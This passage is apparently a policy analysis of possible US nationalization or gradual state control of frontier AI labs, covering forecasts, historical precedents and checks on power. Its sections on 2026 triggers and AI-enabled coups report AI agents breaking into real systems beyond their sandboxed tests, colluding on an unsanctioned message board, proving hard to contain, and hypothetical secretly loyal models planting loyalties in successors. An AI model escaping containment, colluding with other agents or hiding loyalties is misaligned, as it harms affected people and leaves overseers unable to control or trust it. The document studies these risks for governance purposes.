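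They concluded early in their research that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. It cares a great deal about cyberweapons and keeping technology from China, and much less about how a shop uses a chatbot. If officials can control the sensitive uses by other means, it is unclear what they would gain from ownership.

The Cairo Review also expects the labs to stay private. It argues that each time Washington restricts an American model, foreign customers have more reason to use open-weight Chinese models, which Washington cannot withdraw. If Washington wants the world to use American AI, it therefore has to intervene sparingly, or at least predictably.

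This argument has weaknesses too. A takeover would be expensive only while the companies are highly valued. Schneier and Sanders favor nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if investors give up on them, which is when the labs would be cheapest and least able to resist. The concern about harming innovation also becomes weaker as AI models do more of the research.

Events in 2026 only partly support the claim that the other levers are enough. The government used them to get early access to models and the withdrawal of Fable 5, but they did not get Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon could tolerate Anthropic's refusal only because other labs accepted similar terms.

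Cheng and Katzke also predicted that the United States would not slow frontier AI without an international agreement that included China. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is a partial counterexample because Anthropic lost 18 days of sales, but its research continued.

### Is a single project inevitable?

In an appendix to their research note, Hadshar and Davidson answer three arguments that AGI development will end up in one project whatever anyone prefers. One is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. They reply that rising costs lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. Suppose AGI costs $100 billion to train and brings in $250 billion. Two developers that split the revenue would get $125 billion each, enough to cover their costs. If it brought in only $150 billion, they would get $75 billion each and one would have to leave. This assumes that competition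 doesn't reduce total revenue. A price war could, so two developers might need revenue well above twice the cost of training. Hadshar and Davidson add that competition may produce enough innovation to pay for the duplicated work, and that antitrust law discourages monopolies.

Another argument is that the first lab to automate its own research could gain a lead that nobody could close. One response is that this risk is serious but governments could prevent it. A government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. It could also require the leader to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Both remedies depend on officials acting before the gap opens, an assumption that is also the weakest part of Aschenbrenner's case.

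The third argument is that national security will force the government to get involved. Hadshar and Davidson agree, but point out that the government can do so through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies. They still consider a single project plausible.

### If the companies keep the upper hand

A government could also fail to gain much control. Aschenbrenner warns that the chief executive of a private lab with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government without the employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. Less dramatically, the labs could reach superintelligence while Congress is still debating who should regulate it.

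The companies' best models are also becoming harder for outsiders to see. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Most of the government's power in 2026 came from its influence over releases and sales, and it can't block a release if a company uses its best model only for its own research. Officials may also know less than they need to. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

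But the companies need the government's help with chips, electricity, building permits and access to foreign markets, as The Cairo Review points out. They also depend on cloud providers that can report them, as Amazon did in June. And a company that kept its best models in-house would lose revenue while its bills for computing power kept growing. The companies may therefore keep their advantage only until a crisis. The Cairo Review identifies this as the main American risk, because the government would then intervene hastily and on doubtful legal grounds.

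### A forecasting workshop

The most careful estimate comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The participants imagined that, by the end of 2035, an American developer had built "AIR-10", an AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. They then estimated the probability that a US government-led project had built and acquired it.

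The average answer was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Participants also gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the best possible estimate, and these averaged 11% to 61%. They divided the 34% among five kinds of project:

- The government leads a consortium of labs: 14%
- One private contractor agrees to do the work: 9%
- A government lab does the work from start to finish: 4%
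- The government nationalizes a company partway through: 4%
- The government legally compels a company to do the work: 3%

Participants favoured a consortium partly because officials would not have to choose one company over the others. The participants also thought nationalization would be unpopular and might make employees resign.

A project counted as government-led only if officials decided when training started and stopped and the government got the finished model for its own use. A law that only let the president halt training would not count, nor would one that only made companies hand over a copy of the model. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire AIR-10 after a company had built it, which would not count either. The chance of substantial government control is therefore higher than 34%.

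The economist Sebastien Laye wrote in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that the exercise had confirmed that a new Manhattan Project was "not even in the cards". A one-in-three chance is too high for that description, but he is right that the participants doubted the government would run the work itself.

Four workshop participants thought that AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could organize a project. This concern has grown since the workshop. In November 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. But the government has also shown it is more willing to intervene than many people expected in 2025. It is hard to say which change matters more.

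### Prediction markets

Prediction markets let people bet on future events, so prices can be read as probabilities. On Kalshi, which uses real money, the price for government control of an AI company was 37% on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap, and 40% later that spring, according to Octagon AI. The figures for Manifold, which uses play money, come from its own pages, including *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* and *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*, and from the tracking site CoinRithm, which copies the first of those questions and *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* The table also includes an estimate from the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) and one from the forecasting site Metaculus, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite.

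| Question | Where | Probability | When | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a government project develop transformative AI? | Metaculus | 13% | 2025 | Not given |
| Will the US take operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030? | Kalshi | 40% | Spring 2026 | 419 contracts |
| Will any frontier AI company undergo soft nationalization by 1 January 2030? | Manifold | 79% | June 2026 | 12 forecasters |
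| Will any undergo hard nationalization by then? | Manifold | 47% | September 2025 | 9 traders |
| Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030? | Manifold | 65% | June 2026 | 39 forecasters |
| Will the US take control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030? | Manifold | 21% | February 2026 | 88 traders |
| The same question about Anthropic | Manifold | 23% | April 2026 | 23 traders |
| Will the US functionally seize control of Anthropic by the end of 2027? | Manifold | 14% | April 2026 | 4 traders |
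| Will the US government own any of Anthropic by January 2027? | FutureSearch | 20% | June 2026 | Not given |

The Manifold and Kalshi forecasts are inconsistent. Manifold's definition of hard nationalization requires the government to own most of a company or control it comprehensively, for example by making all its staff federal employees. That should be less likely than Kalshi's "operational control" of any AI company or project, but Manifold's probability was higher.

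Few people had bet on most of these questions, so the prices are weak evidence. A winning Kalshi contract normally pays one dollar, so 419 contracts amount to a few hundred dollars. In April the Kalshi price fell nine points and recovered within two days, and Octagon AI could not find a reason. The OpenAI question has more traders, but its probability jumped 15 points when Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, so it partly reflects how persuasive people found him.

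Much of the 79% forecast for soft nationalization is a forecast of strict regulation, because strict regulation could meet Manifold's definition. A company qualifies if it falls under two of three kinds of federal control. Permanent government liaisons with broad oversight would satisfy one, and unusually strict cybersecurity rules would satisfy another. Nuclear plants, which have resident inspectors, already work under similar conditions. The SAFE AI Act alone might nearly meet the definition.

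### The government's role in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes how they thought events might go but gives no probability of nationalization. An invented company, OpenBrain, stands for the leading American lab.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the Pentagon starts contracting OpenBrain directly in late 2026. In February 2027 someone in the administration suggests nationalizing the company, and a staff member writes the president a memo with options ranging from business as usual to a full takeover. His advisers from the technology industry warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds security requirements to the contract. China then steals the model's weights, and the government becomes more involved. In one of the two endings,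 the United States combines its leading AI projects, and a committee of company leaders and officials ends up in charge.

Real American officials moved faster than those in the scenario. The Pentagon signed contracts with four AI companies in July 2025, more than a year earlier than in the scenario, and by February 2026 it was threatening to use the Defense Production Act against one of them. But the president in the scenario holds back for a reason close to the one Cheng and Katzke give, and the takeover comes only after a theft and an alarming discovery about the AI's behaviour.

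### What past takeovers suggest

The US government has taken over private businesses many times, but seldom for reasons that apply to AI labs. Leaving out the routine closure of failed banks, eight episodes stand out between 1917 and 2026:

- 1917–18: During the First World War, the government ran the railways and then the telephone and telegraph networks.
- 1939: The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, bought most of the electricity system of a large private utility.
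- 1941–46: Presidents seized dozens of plants, mines and railways, mostly because of labour disputes.
- 1950–52: President Truman seized the railways and then the steel mills, which the Supreme Court made him return.
- 1971–76: Two federally backed companies, Amtrak and Conrail, took over services from failing railways.
- 1984: The agency that insures bank deposits took about 80% of Continental Illinois, a large failing bank.
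- 2001: After the attacks of 11 September, Congress replaced most private airport screeners with federal employees.
- 2008–09: The government took control of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, the insurer AIG and General Motors.

If *k* such episodes happened in 110 years and they come at random, the chance of at least one in any three years is 1 − e^(−3*k*/110). The table applies this to 2027–2029.

| Cases counted | Episodes | Chance in three years |
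|---|---|---|
| All of them | 8 | 20% |
| Without the rescues of failing companies | 5 | 13% |
| Without the rescues and wars | 2 | 5% |
| Peacetime takeovers of the healthy leaders of a fast-growing industry | 0 | About 3% |

The formula would give zero for the last row, so that figure uses a standard correction that adds one imaginary takeover and two imaginary years. All four figures are for a takeover in at least one industry. The chance for AI would be lower unless AI were the most likely target.

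The US government's takeover of the railways in 1917 depended heavily on the circumstances. The country had been at war for eight months and traffic was badly congested. Congress had already passed a law that let the president take over transport in wartime. The owners received rent based on their earlier earnings, and got the railways back in 1920. No comparable law exists for AI labs, but the labs may be coming to resemble such industries. jhallard argues that they now have a lot in common with heavy industry, because they control huge amounts of land, buildings, electricity and computing power, and that the government has long experience of redirecting physical capital.

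A long historical average may also understate how willing the current government is to intervene. The Council on Foreign Relations sees the Trump administration's interventions as part of a single, evolving pattern. But most of them have been deals and shareholdings, which are much less drastic than the eight takeovers above.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney instead examined who had built 35 important American technologies. Government-led projects accounted for 23% of past AI developments, 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of technologies with both civilian and military uses, 63% of ambitious scientific projects and 78% of very expensive projects. When each group was weighted equally, their statistical tool gave a 59% chance of a government-led AIR-10, with a range of 21% to 88%. But the government did not nationalize a private project partway through in any of the 35 cases. This record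 suggests that a government is fairly likely to lead the development of a major technology but unlikely to seize one that private companies are already building.

TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) suggests another precedent, the ban on private nuclear weapons, though the government never had to take a nuclear arsenal away from a company.

### Did the triggers of 2026 lead to a takeover?

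The Cairo Review names four events that could move Washington towards direct control: a model with dangerous new abilities, a major development that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a geopolitical shock. At least two happened in some form during 2026.

According to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), the events of that year made old scenarios about AI look "considerably less hypothetical". When Anthropic's Mythos model showed dangerous new abilities, the government responded with classified tests and temporary export controls but left the model with the company.

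Break-ins by AI agents into outside systems came closest to being a development that officials learned about too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a setup mistake had given the models internet access. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September, according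 to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

This is close to the demonstration that Aschenbrenner expected would prompt a government project, but nobody took control of a lab. The White House settled for its voluntary accord with the companies, and California sued OpenAI.

Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. By early December it was too soon to know how the government would respond, though three bills in Congress would let officials block dangerous models.

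Military dependence on Claude never became severe, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. There was no geopolitical shock on the scale The Cairo Review describes, such as a Chinese breakthrough that threatened America's lead.

These events suggest that a clear warning is not enough to produce a government project. They are weaker evidence about what would follow a disaster. The Australian prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. After the attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people, Congress put airport screening under federal control within ten weeks. An AI incident with many deaths could still change American politics very quickly.

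### Does a more powerful state seize more readily?

If legal obstacles were the main barrier to a takeover, China would be the country most likely to nationalize its labs. The Communist Party faces no independent courts and has far more power over private companies than an American president does. In *AI 2027*, China starts to nationalize AI research in mid-2026 and sends most of its new chips to one secure site, where its best researchers eventually work together.

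By June 2026 Beijing had not nationalized its AI labs, according to The Cairo Review. It could steer them without owning them, and they need talented engineers, commercial customers and the freedom to experiment. A nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with plenty of state computing power. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the place of private companies in the Chinese economy.

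According to the Cairo Review, Beijing might go further if an indispensable lab resisted its guidance, if there were a serious accident or a crisis over Taiwan, if American labs crossed a dangerous threshold first, or if the state lost control over computing power. Even then, Beijing would probably start with tighter licences and direct instructions.

China's experience supports Cheng and Katzke's view that a government with effective means of controlling companies has little need to own them. Chinese officials can usually just tell a lab what to do. China's example gives less reason to think the United States will avoid nationalization, because the US government has weaker controls and companies can challenge them in court. American officials who cannot get a lab to cooperate have a stronger reason to want to take it over, but they would need a law that Congress has not passed.

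## Checks on power under a single government project

A single government project would weaken almost every check that now limits frontier AI developers, but it would add some that no private company faces, such as a budget that Congress has to approve. These public checks have often worked badly in secret programmes, and they depend on human officials whose work AI might take over. Leaving superintelligence to private companies is also dangerous, and Aschenbrenner thinks it is more so.

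### What happens to each check

The table assumes a project like the one Aschenbrenner describes, in which the labs have merged and officials decide who may use the models.

| Check | Effect | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Gone inside the United States | The labs merge, or lose the chips they need to compete |
| Courts | Weaker | Fewer people are able to sue, and secrecy hides the evidence |
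| Legislature | Stronger on paper | Congress pays for the project, but few members may know what it does |
| Company rules on use | Gone | Officials write the rules and can rewrite them |
| Staff | Weaker | Researchers need clearances, have no rival lab to join, and may lose their jobs to AI |
| Shareholders and boards | Gone or nearly powerless | The state buys out the owners, or leaves them a share of the profits and no say |
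| Press and outside researchers | Much weaker | Nobody outside can test the models, and publishing secrets may be a crime |
| Allied states | Depends on the terms | They lose their choice of American suppliers but could negotiate a formal say |

A court can act only if somebody brings a case. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon in March 2026 because it was a separate company with its own money and lawyers. The director of a government project could hardly sue the president. A citizen who suspected the project of spying on her would have to show that it had affected her personally. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and human rights groups could not challenge a secret programme they feared was intercepting their calls, because they could not prove that it was.

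Staff who objected would have patchy legal protection. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that federal law protects contractors' employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but that such a danger is hard to prove with AI because experts disagree so much about the risks. Some agencies have dissent channels for formally challenging policy, but it is unclear whether whistleblower law protects the employees who use them.

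### Why rivals matter

Hadshar and Davidson oppose a merger mainly because it would eliminate competing labs. One organization would have the resources of several, and nobody else would have both the expertise to notice misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. Competing labs also have to persuade customers that their models serve the customer and not just the developer. In June 2026, officials learned of the weakness in Fable 5 because Amazon, whatever its motives, had found and reported it. A secret government project would have no outside company testing its models.

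A single project would also leave everyone else with less access to advanced AI. Companies that compete for customers try to sell better models sooner and for less money, but a single project would have little reason to do so. Hadshar and Davidson mean future systems that would greatly increase what people can do, not today's chatbots, so anyone without them would have far less power than the people who ran the project.

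The project would also become closer to the president, who has limited time and can work much more closely with one lab than with five. It would gain access to the government's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

A government could try to make up for this with rules, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and banning the project from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson argue that such safeguards would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that stops selling its best models may lose customers to a rival, but a project without rivals loses much less, so its leaders can drop the policy when it becomes inconvenient.

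This is a good argument about access to models, but competition does not enforce every safeguard. It did not make OpenAI or Google hold out for the limits on military use that Anthropic wanted. It also does little if one lab gets far ahead, or if the labs keep their best models for internal use. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a merger would matter less if power were going to concentrate anyway. They think the choice between one project and several matters less than how well either arrangement is designed.

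### AI that makes refusal irrelevant

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group or even one person might use AI to seize a country. Until now, even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

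AI could openly remove a leader's need for cooperation from soldiers and civil servants. If an army replaces soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order. A president could also use AI to replace civil servants who would otherwise leak, delay or resign. The whole army would not have to be replaced, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening.

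AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone. In the scenario that worries Davidson and colleagues most, the head of a lab replaces the engineers with obedient AI systems and tells these systems to make the next models secretly loyal to him. Those models do the same to their successors, some of which eventually run military equipment. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them, but this deception was basic and easy to discover. In 2025 it would also have been very hard to put a secret loyalty into a leading model without colleagues noticing. That protection weakens as AI takes over the colleagues' work, which Anthropic told investors in 2026 was already happening.

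Finally, a few people might keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to hack military computers, design weapons or plan a technically legal takeover. Senior officials could demand exclusive access on grounds of national security, and might conceal how capable the models were.

A single project makes these dangers worse, mostly because nobody could audit it properly. If the project were far ahead of everyone else, outsiders would not know enough to find a hidden loyalty in its models. If it audited itself, the AI systems doing the audit might be compromised too. An army that buys from several equally good labs can use one lab's system to watch another's. With a single supplier, the same flaw or hidden loyalty could be in every system the government runs.

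Davidson and colleagues imagine "Project Prometheus", an American project that starts in 2030. Its director replaces his researchers with AI, has it plant a loyalty to him in every later model, and finally orders the army's robots to surround the White House. The president is the victim in this story, so a project would need protection from its own managers as well as from politicians.

All of this requires AI much more capable than anything that existed in April 2025. The scenario involving secret loyalties is also speculative, since Davidson and colleagues do not demonstrate a hidden loyalty that survives several generations of training. The argument about refusal assumes less, because it applies whenever leaders can get important work done without people who might refuse.

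### The case for trusting the state

Aschenbrenner thinks that somebody will have to command superintelligence, and that in a democracy it should be the elected government. "Imagine if Elon Musk had final command of the nuclear arsenal," he writes in *Situational Awareness*. The American military could already kill almost every civilian in the country or seize power. To prevent this, Americans rely on the Constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, rather than on private companies with nuclear weapons of their own. Those checks have worked for a very long time.

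Companies have a much worse record than governments at checking power. Aschenbrenner says that the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days. He adds that the labs have so few internal controls that an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed.

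*AI-Enabled Coups* supports part of his case. Davidson and colleagues consider leaders of AI projects the likeliest people to plant secret loyalties, and think a chief executive could easily demand obedient AI inside a private company. That executive can't be voted out or impeached, and with several labs there are several executives who might try. Spreading powerful models more widely is also risky. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that once competitors and open models match Mythos's hacking abilities, a smaller group could disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment.

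Aschenbrenner is persuasive about who should command military AI, but his argument does not require a single developer. The Air Force commands its own aircraft although several companies build them. A government could likewise keep military AI in its chain of command and buy it from several labs, as Davidson and colleagues recommend.

A more serious problem is that his list of proven institutions includes the generals who refuse illegal orders. American institutions have more than two centuries of practice at restraining leaders, but all of those leaders needed human subordinates.

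### Public checks in secret programmes

Some checks apply only to public bodies. Congress can refuse to fund a government programme, and the Senate can reject the people nominated to run it. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can demand documents and question staff. Officials swear to uphold the Constitution, which restrains the government but mostly does not apply to private companies.

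These checks work only if somebody outside the programme knows enough about it. For the most sensitive covert operations, a president may inform only eight congressional leaders. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate a secret surveillance programme because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from a newspaper in December 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* records that the commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional".

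Inspectors general usually see more information than members of Congress do, but the secretary of defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain intelligence and operational matters, and must tell Congress when doing so. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

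### How the Manhattan Project hid from Congress

The Roosevelt administration first paid for the atomic bomb with money that Congress had approved for other things. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, reports that when this was no longer enough, in 1944, officials asked a few congressional leaders for $800 million. The leaders hid it in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production", and only seven or eight members knew what it was for. Edmondson read the floor debates and found no questions about it.

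Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee investigating wasteful war spending, asked about a mysterious plant in Washington state. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman later served as vice president for almost three months and learned about the bomb only after Roosevelt died.

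By February 1945 members of Congress were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, described his response in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). He had told a House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion and declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object. Representative Albert Engel was more stubborn and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that even he did not know what the project was. He then advised Stimson, the secretary of war, to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he believed would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

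Engel eventually got a tour of the Oak Ridge site. According to General Groves, whose account Edmondson treats with caution, the visiting congressmen were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money.

Congress's control of the budget therefore let a determined member ask about waste, but it gave Congress as a whole no chance to decide whether to build the bomb or how to use it. The press was not an effective check either. Aftergood (2014) reports that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, but no public debate followed. When Speaker of the House Sam Rayburn learned that a reporter had heard the secret, he appealed to the man's patriotism, and the reporter did not publish it.

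Aschenbrenner agrees that an AGI project should not repeat this, so he wants the Senate to confirm its key officials. But Congress could know that the project existed, who ran it and what it cost without knowing what the models could do or who was using them.

### Civilian control after 1946

After the war, Congress had to decide who would run the atomic programme. The War Department drafted the May–Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large role. Many scientists at Oak Ridge and elsewhere opposed it, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, and Truman withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon proposed a civilian commission instead. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how Groves objected to McMahon's bill for its weak security provisions and the limited role it gave the military. The scientists had kept quiet during the war, but once they could speak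 in public, their opposition helped change the law.

The U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created an Atomic Energy Commission with five full-time members. They needed Senate confirmation and served staggered terms. The president could remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The commission owned the fissionable material and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. The armed forces had a committee with a right to information about military matters and could appeal to the president if they disagreed with the commission.

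Under Truman, the civilian commission also held almost the whole nuclear stockpile because of fears that the military might use the weapons too soon, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military obtained nearly all of the weapons, although it still needed the president's authority to use one. Because the law had always let the president order the commission to hand weapons over, civilian control was a check on the military but hardly limited the president.

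Congress gave itself a stronger position through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had 18 members, exclusive control over nuclear legislation, and a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed" of all the Atomic Energy Commission's work. The committee used that right vigorously, and its record is the best evidence that Congress can oversee a secret technology. But it kept its secrets from the rest of Congress, and one scholar credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, which suggests that a well-informed and powerful committee can still push a programme to go faster. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and passed its right to information on to ordinary committees.

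Congress could probably not give a similar commission the same independence today. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The clause that the Court struck down, quoted in Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026), lists the same three grounds for removal as the 1946 Act. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* interprets the ruling as covering any multi-member agency that exercises executive power, which a commission running an AGI project would surely do. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) calls the ruling a major expansion of presidential control.

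The Supreme Court let a governor of the Federal Reserve keep her job while her case continued, citing the country's tradition of protecting central banking from politics. A new AI commission would have no such tradition to rely on.

### Designs that would keep some checks

Harris and Harris admit that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this" and want strong oversight that does not slow the project too much. Others have proposed more specific safeguards.

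Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project to the main training of new models and testing their safety. It would have to share models almost as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would preserve some expertise outside the project and still give customers a choice. But the companies would depend on the project for their models, and it could cut them off. Sharing the models would also give spies more places to steal them from.

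Hastings-Woodhouse relies more on people inside the project. Her expert board would need a supermajority to let a model move to its next stage. Employees who disagreed with a decision could take their case to a panel outside their own chain of command, as at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them.

Her board would be much weaker if the president could dismiss its members, as *Slaughter* now seems to allow. Congress could instead vote separately on the money for each large training run, a check that would not depend on who held which job. But this would be slow, and legislators would need to understand what they were voting on. The dissent panel would be of little use once AI did most of the work, unless the project deliberately kept people in important roles.

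Davidson and colleagues propose dividing control of military AI so that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Large operations could require approval from several senior officers, and courts might be able to veto unlawful ones. A president would probably object that this interferes with the commander in chief's powers, and officers would worry about delays in wartime.

Another proposed check is for AI systems to refuse illegal orders and to alert independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup. This would replace some of the protection lost when automation removes people who might refuse. But in a constitutional crisis, officials may disagree about which orders are legal, and whoever controls the training can remove the refusals. Commanders may also not want such systems, and the D.C. Circuit has held that the Pentagon can exclude a supplier whose product is designed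 not to do certain jobs.

Allies could also hold a veto. Aschenbrenner and Davidson et al. both mention the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use atomic bombs against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945, before the bombing of Hiroshima. But the agreement was secret even from most of Congress, and Britain gave up its veto in January 1948, when it badly wanted American cooperation.

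Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a convincing plan for limiting a single project's power, and ask what would stop the project from ignoring its safeguards once it is powerful enough. Davidson and colleagues answer that some safeguards are hard for one person to remove because other powerful people would lose out. They also expect many would-be coup leaders to be opportunists who would not attempt a difficult coup. They advise avoiding a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and having the safeguards working before AI can meaningfully help with a coup.

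## Checks on power when state control grows by steps

When a government gains control of AI companies gradually, more checks survive than under a single government project. Several labs remain, their staff can move between them, and a company that objects can sue. But officials can get much of what they want through requests, contracts and private deals, which are harder for courts and Congress to review than an open seizure.

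### What happens to each check

The table assumes that the labs stay private and that officials influence them through security rules, contracts and perhaps shareholdings.

| Check | Effect | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Remain, but less independent | Labs compete for official favour as well as for customers |
| Courts | Open to companies, but with less to review | A company can challenge an order more easily than a request |
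| Legislature | Weaker | Requests and deals need no new law and often little new money |
| Company rules on use | Weaker | The government can buy from another lab or punish the one that refuses |
| Staff | Slightly weaker | They can still join a rival, but those on classified work need clearances |
| Shareholders and boards | Intact on paper | Directors may decide that resisting costs more than agreeing |
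| Press and outside researchers | Mixed | They can test public models but cannot see classified uses |
| Allied states | Weaker | They can choose between suppliers, but the same officials influence all of them |

### Requests with no law behind them

OpenAI announced on 26 June 2026 that it was limiting its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI had held back a major product for 12 days without receiving an order.

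A court would have had little to review. People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers final decisions with legal consequences. A request has no legal consequences, and the Act does not cover the president. OpenAI, the obvious plaintiff, had a reason not to sue because it needed the government's goodwill.

Lawyers call this kind of informal pressure "jawboning", and much of it is legal. *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) explains that people have long regarded much of it as a normal part of holding office and as government speech that the First Amendment does not restrict. Officials may persuade a company but may not coerce it into suppressing speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers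 to drop it because of its views. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts tell persuasion from coercion by asking, among other things, whether the listener perceived a threat and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

*The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper* proposes examining the threat, the official's legal authority for it, and the official's power to carry it out. The government's request to OpenAI looks suspect on authority and power. No law clearly let officials delay the model, and two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had shown with Fable 5 that it could take a model offline. But there is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI, which had just published its own proposal for government testing and may have been glad to cooperate.

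Customers would find it even harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pressured platforms into removing their posts. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. According to the digital rights group EFF, such plaintiffs must show that the government caused the harm and that the platform was not acting independently. The users could not show this even with more than 26,000 pages of evidence. A business that wanted GPT-5.6 could have quoted OpenAI's announcement as evidence, but the delay would have ended long before any judgment.

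Officials also risk little by jawboning. According to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, victims cannot sue federal officials for damages over First Amendment violations, and often never learn about the pressure.

This matters more when a company needs approval to earn money from a model. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could use pre-release reviews to extract concessions that might begin with safety and end with restrictions on speech. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refusing the other. As of December 2026, nobody had shown that officials had done anything like this, although secrecy would make such conduct hard to discover.

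### Contracts for companies that agree

*Transactional Administration* (Davidoff Solomon and Zaring, 2018) describes how a president can strike deals with individual companies to avoid the usual public process for making rules. Congress cannot easily supervise the deals, and outsiders who never competed for a contract usually cannot challenge it in court. A company with the right to sue may fear reprisals. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring accept government by deal in a financial crisis, when speed matters most, but think its everyday use damages democracy.

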